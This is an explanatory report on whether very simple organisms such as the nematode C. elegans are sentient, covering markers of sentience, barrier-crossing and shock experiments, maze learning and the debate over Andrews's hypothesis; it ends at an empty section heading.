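# Nematodes, jellyfish, plants and single cells: the simplest organisms proposed as sentient

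## Sentience, the evidence for it, and two kinds of doubt

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience of any kind. A creature is sentient if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, whereas there is presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Few scientists now doubt that mammals and birds are sentient. The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness added octopuses, and the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness described a realistic possibility of sentience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

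Some researchers attribute experience to nematodes such as *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons; to jellyfish and sea anemones, whose neurons form a nerve net (a nervous system that runs through the body with no central brain); to plants, which have no neurons; and to single cells. Others see no reason to attribute experience to any of them. All four groups behave in ways that would often accompany a feeling in a person, but none has a brain much like ours.

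### What sentience is, and what it is not

Authors use "sentience" in two senses. In *Animal sentience*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Jonathan Birch (2022) distinguish a broad sense, which covers any subjective experience, from a narrow one, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom or joy. Debates about animal welfare law usually concern the narrow sense. The neurologist Todd Feinberg argues for the broad sense in *Neurobiological emergentism*, because the word means feeling and we also feel things that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. This report uses the broad sense from here on. Many authors in this debate call the same thing "consciousness" or "subjective experience".

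Nociception is the body's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without pain. When someone touches a hot pan, a spinal reflex pulls the hand away a moment before they feel pain. The spinal cord is also capable of more than reflexes. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, cites experiments in which rats' spinal cords learned to avoid a noxious stimulus after losing all connection with the brain.

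Learning also comes apart from feeling. A phone keyboard learns which words its owner types most, and hardly anybody supposes that it feels anything. People may do some of their own learning in the same blind way. In experiments that Birch describes, distracted volunteers learned to blink at a tone that overlapped with a puff of air to the eye, though they later showed no awareness that the two went together. (Some psychologists dispute this, and maintain that all human learning of this sort requires awareness.)

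Intelligence is distinct from sentience. A chess program can play better than its programmer, but Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, uses chess in its review of the neuroscience as an example of complex behaviour that need not involve consciousness. A newborn baby can solve almost no problems, yet nearly everyone believes it feels pain.

### How researchers infer it

Only humans can tell an experimenter what they feel, so every method starts from humans and works outwards.

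The simplest way to infer sentience is by analogy. The philosopher Michael Tye defends a rule of "same effect, same cause": if a noxious stimulus makes people behave in a certain way because it hurts, and an animal responds in the same way, we may infer that it hurts the animal too, unless we have reason to think the animal's behavior has another cause. Fish are the standard example. Browning and Birch describe experiments in which researchers injected rainbow trout with acetic acid. The trout rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank, beat their gills faster, ate less and took less care to avoid unfamiliar objects. Morphine greatly reduced these effects.

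It is unclear when Tye's "unless" applies. A *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims with thousands of tiny hairs, will also back away from acetic acid or discharge defensive threads at it. Browning and Birch think that even people who believe in fish pain will find it implausible that a lone cell is in pain, and the obvious reason is that the cell has no nervous system. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater, because it blocks an inference that would otherwise hold. But sceptics about fish pain also cite a defeater, which is that fish lack a neocortex (the layered outer part of the mammalian brain). There is no agreed theory of defeaters to explain why a missing nervous system should block the inference and a missing neocortex should not. This gap matters more for worms and plants than for trout, since they lack so much more of what we have.

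A second method is to draw up a list of markers. A marker is a feature of behaviour or anatomy that raises the probability of sentience without proving it, and the usual lists include nociceptors (cells specialised for detecting harm), connections from these to a brain region that integrates information, and a response to painkillers. Birch compares markers to the symptoms of a disease for which there is no blood test: no one symptom settles the diagnosis, but the case grows as more of the cluster turns up. The logic is that of Bayes' rule. On finding a marker, one multiplies the odds of sentience by

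P(marker | sentient) ÷ P(marker | not sentient).

If an organism without feelings is just as likely to show the behaviour, the ratio is 1 and the odds of sentience don't change. Much of the argument over simple organisms is about the ratio's denominator, the probability that an organism without feelings would show the behaviour. A botanist and a panpsychist will also disagree about the starting odds. Two markers that come from the same mechanism add little more evidence than one.

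Lists of this kind also have a separate use in policy. Birch has proposed that lawmakers take precautions for a group of animals once researchers find at least one credible indicator of sentience in it, and some of his critics would require two. Browning and Birch state that this precautionary approach cannot settle which animals are sentient.

The third method is to take a theory of human consciousness and apply it to other creatures. According to global workspace theory, for example, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. The theory has good experimental support in people, who can report what they saw. Birch objects that the theory doesn't specify how much of the human broadcasting network a creature needs. If it needs all of it, no other animal qualifies, but if any broadcasting is enough, very simple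 robots qualify. Less demanding theories apply to more animals, but the evidence for them in humans is weaker because it has to come from patients who cannot report anything.

As a compromise, Birch assumes only that conscious perception makes some mental tasks easier, and then looks for animals that can do those tasks. One candidate is trace conditioning, which means learning to link two stimuli separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air one second later. People seem to learn this only if they notice the relation between the two. Other candidates are quickly unlearning a rule that has reversed and linking what one hears with what one sees. Birch would then try to keep the animal from consciously perceiving the stimulus, as experimenters do with people by flashing a second image immediately after the first. If all these abilities disappeared together while simpler learning survived,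 he would count that as good evidence of consciousness.

### Learning, trade-offs and their controls

Most of the evidence on simple organisms concerns learning, and nearly every dispute about it is over whether the experimenter ruled out a simpler explanation.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Someone who moves to a house by the railway, for example, soon stops noticing the trains. Tired muscles or a sense organ that has stopped firing would produce the same decline. The usual control is to present a different stimulus once the response has faded. A full response shows that the muscles still work, but it does not rule out the sense organ as the cause if the new stimulus is much stronger than the old one. The botanist Lincoln Taiz raises this objection to a well-known plant experiment in UC Santa Cruz's *Plants don't think, they grow*. A better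 test is whether the response to the original stimulus returns after the new one.

Sensitisation is the opposite change, in which an organism responds more to stimuli in general after a strong or harmful one. For example, a person who has just had a fright jumps when the telephone rings.

Habituation and sensitisation need only one stimulus. Associative learning is a change in behaviour that comes from pairing two stimuli, or an action and its result. Sensitisation is easily mistaken for it. Suppose an animal receives a shock after each flash of light and begins to flinch at the light. It may have connected the two, or the shocks may have made it flinch at everything. Experimenters therefore use an unpaired control, a second group that receives the same number of flashes and shocks but at unrelated times. To test whether an animal has learned the result of its own action, they use a yoked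 control, a partner that receives every reward or shock the first animal earns, at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. If the partner's behaviour changes as much, the experiment has not shown that the first animal learned what its action does.

Unlimited associative learning is a richer kind, which Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose as the mark of minimal consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five features:

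- The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
- The stimulus can be new to it, with no built-in or earlier meaning.
- It can build chains, in which a stimulus it has already learned about lends its value to a further one (second-order conditioning).
- It can learn across a gap in time, as in trace conditioning.
- It can quickly revise the value it puts on a stimulus or an action when circumstances change.

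Each feature needs its own test, and some of the tests are awkward. A tone stops when the experimenter switches it off, but a smell may linger through what was meant to be a gap. As far as Birch and colleagues knew, nobody had tested all the features together, even in rats. They credit rats with all of them because rats pass the separate tests.

A motivational trade-off is behaviour that balances a reward against a harm and shifts as either grows or shrinks. In the best-known example, hermit crabs that receive electric shocks inside their shells are less likely to abandon good shells than poor ones. A simple reflex would drive a crab out of either shell at the same level of shock. To show a trade-off, an experimenter has to vary the reward and the harm one at a time, and check that the harm has not merely dulled the animal's senses or slowed it down. An animal with a fixed order of priorities,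 such as "escape first, then eat", would not show a trade-off, because no amount of food would change what it does.

### Where sentience might begin

Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt look for special structures in the brain. Their *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020) describes three levels: life, then nervous systems up to simple brains, then a set of special features that includes elaborate sense organs, maps of the body and the outside world, dense two-way connections, and a coding of things as good or bad. Only vertebrates, arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) reach the third level, so all four groups of simple organisms fall short. Feinberg and Mallatt also suggest a minimum of about 100,000 neurons, with a question mark after the figure. But as they explain in *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, they first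 assumed that animals with mapped senses or complex learning from reward and punishment are conscious, and then examined those animals' nervous systems for further features. The neuron count is therefore not independent evidence against consciousness in the animals they excluded.

Ginsburg and Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as the marker of consciousness. They argue that an animal could not learn this way without eight capacities that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness: broadcasting of information within the brain, binding of features into objects, selective attention, representation of the world and the body, integration over time, an evaluative system, agency, and a distinction between self and other. They find the marker in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives. Present evidence does not establish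 it in any of the four groups, and they conjecture that nematodes lack this kind of learning. But they offer it only as a positive marker, so an organism that fails to show it may still be sentient. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to commentators, they and Birch declined to add a negative marker that would rule out plants, but maintained that there is no positive evidence of consciousness in plants.

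Any moving animal must tell changes in the world from changes caused by its own motion. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that the vertebrate midbrain does this by building a single model of the moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the animal's current needs, and that this model is enough for experience. They think the insect brain does the same job. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) exclude all plants, as well as jellyfish, because they lack a centre, and *C. elegans*, because it lacks spatial senses. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, a newer version of the theory, Klein and Barron (2025) add that slime moulds, which are single-celled for much of their lives, probably don't qualify either. The proposal depends on the premise that the midbrain is sufficient for experience in vertebrates, which Key, Arlinghaus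 and Browman (2016) call questionable in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*.

Biopsychism is the view that all living things, and only living things, are sentient, so it counts nematodes, jellyfish, plants and single cells as sentient. *Near and Dear?* treats this as an extreme position and attributes it to Reber and colleagues.

Panpsychism goes further, holding that some form of experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter. The philosopher Galen Strawson considers experience as basic as electric charge. Panpsychists therefore attribute experience to the matter that makes up all four groups, but this does not by itself make a worm or a fern sentient. A panpsychist can hold that particles have experience and that a fern, as a whole, has none of its own.

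These camps agree on more than one might expect. Birch and colleagues point out that a panpsychist could accept their eight capacities as *sufficient* for consciousness but think they go far beyond what is necessary. A sufficient condition may be all we need to assess a bee, but to assess a jellyfish or plant that fails to meet it, we need to know what is necessary, and evidence from humans helps much less with that.

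### Ignorance and vagueness

Ignorance is doubt about something that has a definite answer we don't know. If someone fills a jar with coins and nobody counts them, the jar still holds an exact number of coins, though perhaps nobody will ever know what it is.

Now take a man who loses his hair one strand at a time. At the start he is clearly not bald and at the end he clearly is. Somewhere in between we hesitate, and counting his hairs does not help, because we could know the exact number and still not know what to say. He is a borderline case, one in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the word applies. This is vagueness, at least on the usual view. (Epistemicists hold that "bald" has an exact boundary which we cannot know, and that would turn baldness into another closed jar.)

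A biologist who says it is uncertain whether a nematode is sentient could mean either kind of doubt. Birch and colleagues express both in one paper. They first say that there is a line somewhere in nature between systems with no experience and systems with some. Near the end, they expect "grey areas". They compare the origin of consciousness with the origin of life, where a bacterium is plainly alive and a sugar molecule plainly is not, but some very simple self-maintaining chemical systems are hard to place.

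The difference affects what research can achieve. If the worm is like the jar, we might learn from a better experiment or theory whether it is sentient, and it makes sense to assign a probability in the meantime. If it is like the balding man, there would be no answer to find, even if we learned everything about its 302 neurons. Both doubts can apply to the same case. If the closed jar contained a worn metal disc that was a borderline case of a coin, opening it would not settle how many coins there were.

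## The nematode C. elegans: what 302 neurons do

*Caenorhabditis elegans* lives in rotting fruit and plant stems, eats bacteria and dies after about three weeks. Nearly all individuals are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs and have 302 neurons. The rest are males, which have 385.

Biologists probably know this animal more completely than any other. Its body is transparent, so researchers can watch single cells at work in a living worm under a microscope. They can also delete a gene, kill one neuron with a laser, or engineer a neuron so that light switches it on, and then watch how the worm's behaviour changes. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of the whole nervous system, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) puts the current counts for the hermaphrodite at about 8,000 chemical synapses,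 where one neuron releases a substance onto the next, and 890 gap junctions, where current passes straight from cell to cell. The neurons drive 132 muscle cells.

Every neuron has a name of three or four letters. Most come in left and right pairs, so "AWA" usually means two cells. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, count 85 sensory neurons and 81 interneurons, which lie between the senses and the muscles; most of the rest are motor neurons. About 180 of the 302 are in a ring and clusters around the throat, the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Signals typically pass from the sensory neurons through three layers of interneurons. The last layer contains the command interneurons, such as AVB, which drives forward crawling, and AVA, which drives backing up.

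The map is only partly like a circuit diagram. About 800 connections occur in every adult, but roughly as many again vary from worm to worm, though these are mostly weak. Zalucki and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of the stable connections lead back towards the senses. The map also leaves out chemicals that drift from one neuron to another without a synapse.

The worm makes only a few movements. It crawls on its side, so it bends towards its belly or its back. It alternates between "runs", in which it crawls forward in a wave, and "pirouettes", in which it backs up, bends sharply and sets off in a new direction. It can also steer gradually during a run. These movements are enough to find food, because a worm that turns less often while a smell is getting stronger will end up near the source, even if nothing in its nervous system registers where the source is.

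### Crossing a barrier to reach food

Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, tested what a worm does when it smells food on the far side of something dangerous. On a plate of agar jelly, they drew a ring, one centimetre across, of concentrated fructose, which draws water out of worms and can kill them. They put ten worms inside the ring and two tiny drops of diacetyl, an odour that signals food, outside it. After 15 minutes they counted how many worms had left the ring.

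When the fructose ring was at 2 M (two moles per litre) and there was no diacetyl outside it, about 30 per cent of the worms left, because worms tend to disperse anyway. With diacetyl outside, 80 per cent left. Mutants without the receptor for diacetyl did not leave more often when it was present, and weaker diacetyl had a smaller effect on normal worms. At 3 M hardly any well-fed worms left, even with the odour. Fifteen minutes without food made no difference, but after an hour about half the worms crossed the 3 M ring, and after five hours still more did. The researchers varied the harm, the reward and the worm's need one at a time, and each change affected how many worms left, as one would expect of a motivational trade-off.

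The circuit begins with two pairs of sensory neurons, AWA and ASH. Diacetyl activates AWA, and fructose activates ASH, which responds to several kinds of harm. Both pairs act through other interneurons on a pair called RIM. Diacetyl lowers RIM's activity and fructose raises it. RIM inhibits the neurons for forward crawling and excites those for backing up, so a worm with an active RIM tends to reverse and turn away. ASH also connects directly to the backing-up neurons.

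RIM has a second effect, which the wiring map doesn't show. It releases tyramine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline, which reaches ASH even though RIM has no synapse there. The tyramine makes ASH respond more strongly to the same amount of sugar, and this drives RIM to release more tyramine. The loop builds up over several minutes. Hunger weakens it by inhibiting RIM. ASH then loses its extra sensitivity, and the worm becomes more likely to cross.

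A small calculation shows how such a circuit can produce a trade-off. All the numbers in it are invented. Let S be the signal from the sugar (2, 3 or 4 for rings of 2, 3 or 4 M), D the signal from diacetyl (4 if it is there, 0 if not) and H the inhibition from hunger (0 for a fed worm, 1.5 for a hungry one). The sugar signal counts double:

RIM = 2S − D − H

If the sum is above 1, RIM releases tyramine, which raises S by half, and we calculate the sum again. If the final sum is above 3, the worm turns back. Otherwise it crosses.

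| Worm | Ring | Diacetyl | First sum | Tyramine | Final sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2 M | No | 4 | Yes | 6 | Turns back |
| Fed | 2 M | Yes | 0 | No | 0 | Crosses |
| Fed | 3 M | Yes | 2 | Yes | 5 | Turns back |
| Hungry | 3 M | Yes | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | Crosses |
| Hungry | 3 M | No | 4.5 | Yes | 7.5 | Turns back |
| Hungry | 4 M | Yes | 2.5 | Yes | 6.5 | Turns back |

Hunger lowers the first sum by only 1.5, but with a 3 M barrier and diacetyl present, it lowers the final sum from 5 to 0.5 because it stops the loop from starting. The hungry worm still turns back if the barrier is strong enough or if there is no food to smell.

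In the example, a fed worm without the loop would stay at 2 and cross the 3 M ring if there was diacetyl outside, but would stay at 6 and turn back if there was none. Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in mutants that lacked the tyramine receptor on ASH. Real worms vary more than the table shows, and some leave when most stay, perhaps because RIM's activity fluctuates at random. Simple addition may also be the wrong model. A conference abstract on WormBase, a database of worm research, uses simulations to reject a linear sum in RIM and proposes something closer to a detector of signals that arrive together.

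The evidence for the loop is strong, since the researchers could break it and restore it. They engineered worms in which histamine silences RIM. With RIM silenced, about half the fed worms crossed the 3 M ring, the same share as after an hour without food. Combining the silencing with an hour of hunger had no further effect. When the researchers added tyramine to the plate, hungry worms behaved like fed ones, unless they lacked the receptor. Five hours of hunger made even the receptor mutants cross more often, so longer hunger must also act in some other way.

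An hour without food therefore acts largely by making the neuron that detects the danger less sensitive. This differs from weighing an unchanged harm against a greater need for food, but counting the worms outside the ring cannot alone distinguish the two.

Earlier groups had used a barrier of copper, which is toxic to worms, with diacetyl on the other side. Hungry worms crossed this barrier more readily too. The balance between copper and odour depended partly on HEN-1, a protein that passes between two other interneurons, but Ghosh and colleagues note that hunger still had its effect without it. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* attributes the effect of hunger on barrier crossing to insulin-like signals from the intestine. Genes also affect whether worms cross a barrier. According to *On collective behavior in C. elegans*, worms from wild strains crossed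 a stripe of repellent odour to reach an attractive one, while the standard laboratory strain generally did not.

Zalucki and colleagues describe a similar trade-off with octanol, an odour that worms avoid. Worms on food back away from dilute octanol quickly, while hungry worms take longer to reverse. Food has this effect partly through serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. Tyramine counteracts serotonin in this circuit, making ASH less responsive, whereas at the fructose ring it makes ASH more responsive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance*, found another circuit that includes ASH and RIM, in which negative feedback adjusts how strongly worms avoid mild and medium concentrations. Even in the best-mapped nervous system, we can't predict from the wiring what a neuron will do in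 a given situation.

### The response to electric shock

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (2023), Tee, Young and colleagues put worms on a small patch of bacteria and passed alternating current through the agar. A worm on food normally crawls at about 0.1 millimetres per second. At 30 volts across six centimetres, worms sped up to two or three times that and left the food. Five seconds of current kept them moving fast for a minute and a half. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up when it stopped. After 45 seconds at this voltage, they kept moving fast for more than two minutes.

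Worms usually crawl faster off food than on it, so leaving the patch might have caused the speedup. But when the researchers covered the whole plate with bacteria, the worms sped up just as much. When they laid the bacteria out in three stripes, worms crossed in and out of the food with no significant change of speed. Heat wasn't the cause either, since five seconds of current did not measurably warm the agar. The current also wasn't simply making the muscles contract. Suppressing a calcium channel gene in the neurons made the response much weaker, and giving mutants with a defect in this gene a working copy only in their muscles did not restore the response.

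Tee and colleagues suggest that the worms may be in an emotional state "akin to fear". They rely on a framework by David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, which lists four hallmarks of emotion in animals: the state outlasts its cause, grows with the strength of the cause, is good or bad for the animal, and affects how the animal responds to other things.

The first of these is well supported. The speeding lasts many times longer than the shock, and mutants that cannot process certain neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) keep it up for much longer, so something in the normal worm actively ends it. The evidence that the response grows with the shock is mixed. The effect of 75 volts lasted longer than that of 30 volts, but after a minute at 75 volts the worms did not speed up. For the other two hallmarks, the researchers rely mainly on the worms' indifference to food. Fear could explain that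 indifference, but so could a fixed rule to escape first and eat later, or escape movements that block signals from food. A better test would be whether worms learn to avoid a smell that comes just before a shock.

Electricity is also an odd stimulus because it can act directly on nerves and muscles. In a different set-up, Risley, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs*, found that electric shock left worms briefly paralysed and twitching before they crawled normally again. They were developing a test for seizures and did not describe the behaviour as fear.

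### What worms learn

Worms habituate to gentle touch and to harmless smells. They also learn about food, which is what most conditioning experiments use.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes worms ill, but at first it attracts them more than the harmless bacteria they eat in the laboratory. In 2005 Zhang and colleagues gave worms a choice of bacteria in a maze with eight arms. *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans* reports that within a few hours of exposure the worms had learned to avoid the smell of the harmful bacteria and were more attracted to the smell of familiar harmless ones. In experiments at Rockefeller University, reported by The Scientist in 2016, worms that met harmful bacteria early in life avoided the smell for the rest of their lives, while worms that met them later soon stopped avoiding it.

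Salt normally attracts worms, but it strongly repels them after they spend 15 minutes or more in salt without food. The aversion lasts less than five minutes. Becerra and colleagues trace the change to adaptation and sensitisation in three sensory neurons, including ASH. The absence of food matters, so fatigue in the salt-sensing neurons can't be the whole explanation. Although the change resembles learning to associate salt with hunger, the worm need not have formed anything as specific as an expectation.

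Worms can also associate temperature with food. They avoid conditions in which they have starved, and the University of Tokyo's *Dancing worms reveal how senses are combined and understood in the brain* describes how they combine several senses to do so. Hunger is the usual punishment in such experiments. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* distinguishes this from learning to avoid a cue that predicts pain or injury, which experimenters test in fruit flies with shocks. The many studies of worm learning therefore provide rather little evidence about learning from bodily harm.

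Becerra and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of a conscious worm, cite experiments in which worms failed at trace conditioning, where a time gap separates the two stimuli. They also know of no case of worms lastingly reversing an arbitrary association. They are more hopeful about second-order conditioning, because worms show context conditioning (learning that depends on the surroundings) and blocking (failing to learn about a new cue when a familiar one already predicts the outcome). But neither shows that a learned stimulus can pass its value on to another stimulus, which Ginsburg and Jablonka require.

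### Can a worm learn a place?

In a typical T-maze experiment, an animal walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze, finds food in the left or right arm, and later has to remember which arm it was. A rat can use what it sees, but *C. elegans* has no eyes, and it is not obvious how it could even tell that it is in a maze.

In *Caenorhabditis elegans learning in a structured maze is a multisensory behavior* (2021), Gourgou, Adiga and colleagues found that worms learned in a single session which arm of a maze held food. They let each worm explore a maze with food in one arm, then moved those that found it to a clean maze without any. Just over 70 per cent chose the same side again. When the first maze had no food, the worms split evenly between the two sides of the second. The memory lasted less than five minutes. The researchers ruled out stray odours and the earth's magnetic field, and concluded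 that the worms had linked the food to the touch of the maze and the position of their own bodies.

*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* interprets this as a plan of action held in working memory. It reports that 75 per cent of the worms that succeeded in the second maze also repeated their earlier choice of crawling along the floor or the wall.

In *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?*, Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero (2022) offer a simpler explanation, based on a computer model by Sakelaris and colleagues. Finding the food strengthens one connection in the circuit that bends the body, and for a few minutes afterwards the worm veers slightly to one side. It drifts to the wall on that side of the stem and follows it into the correct arm, without having to recognise the junction or make a choice there. Such a bias could be useful at the edge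 of a patch of bacteria, where food that was on the left a moment ago is probably still on the left. It could also be a useless side effect of other learning.

This explanation doesn't account for worms that roll over between the two mazes. Because the worm lies on its side, the strengthened connection makes it bend towards its belly or its back, and after a roll the same bend would take it the wrong way. About half of the worms did roll over, but they still chose the correct side. Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero infer that the worm can detect which side it is lying on and correct for it. That would be more sophisticated than one might expect of 302 neurons, but the worm would still be using information about its own posture, not the location of the food.

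Dopamine also affects how worms behave in mazes. In the T-shaped and U-shaped channels that Qin and Wheeler built, worms used smell to favour one direction, and this preference depended on dopamine. The hermaphrodite has only eight dopamine neurons. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Muralidhara and Hardege, 2025) links them to behaviours as different as crawling and egg-laying, and Zalucki and colleagues note that they respond to touch and release dopamine when the worm meets bacteria. A worm without dopamine may therefore do badly in a maze because it doesn't detect the food properly, or because it crawls differently. The maze results don't establish that worms find food rewarding, even though dopamine is involved in reward in mammals.

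Klein and Barron deny that the worm has any model of the space around it. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms in the T-maze use sensory maps and so should count as having experiences by Klein and Barron's own standard. If the turning bias explains the result, this reply fails, because a worm can veer left without representing anything to its left. Becerra and colleagues themselves describe the worm's mapping of objects as limited and its search for food as close to a biased random walk. They point out that fruit fly larvae search the same way, although several theories count flies as conscious.

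The worm smells mainly with four pairs of neurons. AWA and AWC detect attractive odours, while AWB and ASH detect repellent ones. The worm can detect far more odours than it has pairs of these neurons, so many odours must share a neuron, where they can interfere with each other. Cohen and colleagues found that worms sometimes choose between odours in ways that economists would call irrational. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) draw attention to that result in *Addendum*, alongside their own study, which traced irrational choices to interactions inside single sensory neurons. In such cases the inconsistency arises before the signals reach any interneuron that could compare the options.

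## The dispute over what the nematode's behaviour shows

Many researchers count the hermit crab's trade-off between shocks and shells as evidence that crabs feel pain. If they are right, the nematode's trade-off between sugar and food seems to be evidence that nematodes do too, although biologists have long presumed that nematodes feel nothing. Either the nematode is a serious candidate for sentience, or these tests are weaker evidence of sentience in crabs and insects than people suppose.

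### Scoring the worm on the crab's markers

The best-known set of tests comes from the London School of Economics (LSE). *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies and scored animals on eight markers, all related to pain. Its criteria led to an amendment that brought crabs and lobsters into Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill. The middle column of this table is based on the short explanations in a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024).

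| Marker | What the animal must have or do | The worm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Receptors for harmful stimuli | Yes, including ASH |
| 2. Sensory integration | A brain region that combines information from different senses | Yes, in the nerve ring |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Signals about harm reach that region | Probably, going by the wiring |
| 4. Analgesia | Pain medication changes its behaviour | Yes, for morphine and heat |
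| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Accepts harm for a good enough reward | Disputed |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Protects an injured body part in flexible ways | No evidence |
| 7. Associative learning | Learns new ways to avoid harm, beyond classical conditioning | Learns, but perhaps not in this way |
| 8. Analgesia preference | Learns to give itself painkillers, and when injured gives up other rewards for them | No evidence |

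In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), Crump, Browning and colleagues are confident that true crabs meet five of the eight criteria, which they call strong evidence of sentience. They call the evidence "substantial" for lobsters, crayfish, and hermit crabs and their relatives, which meet three.

In *"All animals are conscious"* (2024), the philosopher Kristin Andrews applied the same list to *C. elegans* and found ample support for four markers: nociception, sensory integration, analgesia and associative learning. Four markers count as substantial evidence on the LSE scale, and lobsters have only three. Zalucki and colleagues, who are sceptics, would also credit the worm with motivational trade-offs, giving it five markers, as many as true crabs.

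The score for nociception is secure, since biologists learned much of what they know about nociceptors from this worm. For sensory integration, Andrews relies on a map of the nerve ring in which separate circuits carry sensory information to a common place, where it is combined and leads to action. Signals from different senses do meet there, though one could quibble about whether such a small cluster of neurons has "regions". Neither Andrews nor Zalucki and colleagues count integrated nociception, which is odd, because the neuron ASH detects harm and connects to interneurons that also receive signals about food.

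Morphine changes how quickly worms respond to heat, and the size of the effect depends on the dose. This meets the analgesia marker as written. But a drug could slow the response by acting on the nociceptors or the muscles, even if the worm feels nothing. In a commentary on Crump and colleagues, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues more generally that their markers do not cleanly separate nociception from pain and are not obviously independent of one another.

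The LSE team did not accept the worm's barrier crossing as a motivational trade-off, because it looked to them like one reflex inhibiting another. Andrews accepts this for the sake of argument and leaves the trade-off marker out of her count.

Her argument is weaker on associative learning. Worms do learn by association, but the marker, as defined above, requires an animal to learn new ways of avoiding harm, and to do so by more than classical conditioning (learning that one stimulus predicts another). The worms that learned to avoid harmful bacteria did learn from harm, but they may have learned only that a certain smell goes with illness.

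Nobody credits the worm with the other two markers. Branding notes in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that in 2016 Feinberg and Mallatt took two observations as evidence against sentience in roundworms. The worms don't give themselves painkillers or rewards, and they seem to make no trade-offs. The barrier experiments have at least cast doubt on the observation about trade-offs.

A strict scorer could reject both trade-offs and learning and still count four criteria as met, by adding integrated nociception to the three that remain. But the four are not separate pieces of evidence, because an animal with 302 neurons that has nociceptors and somewhere to combine its senses would almost certainly connect the two.

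### Andrews's working hypothesis

Andrews responds to the score by proposing to stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She sees two other options: accepting that worms are conscious, or rejecting the particular markers they meet.

Andrews argued earlier, in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), that the marker approach almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to investigate, even a sponge. The history of research on the worm supports her. About thirty years ago, biologists assumed that *C. elegans* was too simple to learn. When they looked, they found short-term memory, long-term memory and several kinds of learning.

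Andrews extends her argument to sponges. A sponge has no brain, but its larvae swim, avoid light, and take account of rubble and films of bacteria when they settle. If somebody found that larvae trade darkness off against rubble, that single marker would leave us agnostic about sponges under the LSE method. We could call sentience unlikely only after good research had failed to find the other seven markers. The discovery would also not count against trade-offs as a marker. Researchers who follow this method can therefore hardly ever conclude that an animal is not sentient, and on Andrews's reading no result would make them drop a marker.

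She thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness to determine which animals are conscious. To develop one, she proposes that scientists start from the working hypothesis that all animals are conscious and ask how each is conscious instead of whether it is.

This starting point has a precedent. Closer To Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains* recounts her argument that Francis Crick and Christof Koch helped to make consciousness a scientific subject by assuming, without first proving it, that "higher mammals" have some of its essential features. Andrews wants to make the same assumption about simpler animals, because a science that studies only brains like ours has a sample of one. The results of studying such brains have also been discouraging so far. In *What is it like to be a crab?*, Andrews describes how Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that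 science would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, and gave him the wine in 2023.

The proposal is circular, because a theory built on the assumption that worms are conscious will imply that they are, and so cannot tell us whether the assumption is true. Branding calls the underlying problem a catch-22, since we need a general theory to know which animals are conscious but cannot build one without already knowing. Andrews avoids the problem by assuming that worms are conscious. She could reply that researchers can later drop a working hypothesis, and that they can still compare states within one animal, such as a worm when it is active and when it is under anaesthetic. But it is hard to say what finding in the worm would lead them to drop the hypothesis.

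It is also unclear why the hypothesis should cover all animals and only animals. Sponges have no neurons, and neither do plants, so without a theory on which neurons are necessary for sentience, we also have no theoretical basis for limiting the hypothesis to animals.

Others reject her demand for a theory. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* argues that no general theory is attainable, that searching for one can hinder research, and that researchers should work with many markers instead. Mazor (2026), in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, worries that claims about experience in other beings are often untestable, so the field may produce theories that reaffirm what people already do. This is at least as much a reason to distrust the usual default, that simple animals feel nothing, as it is to distrust Andrews's default.

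### Grounds for excluding the worm

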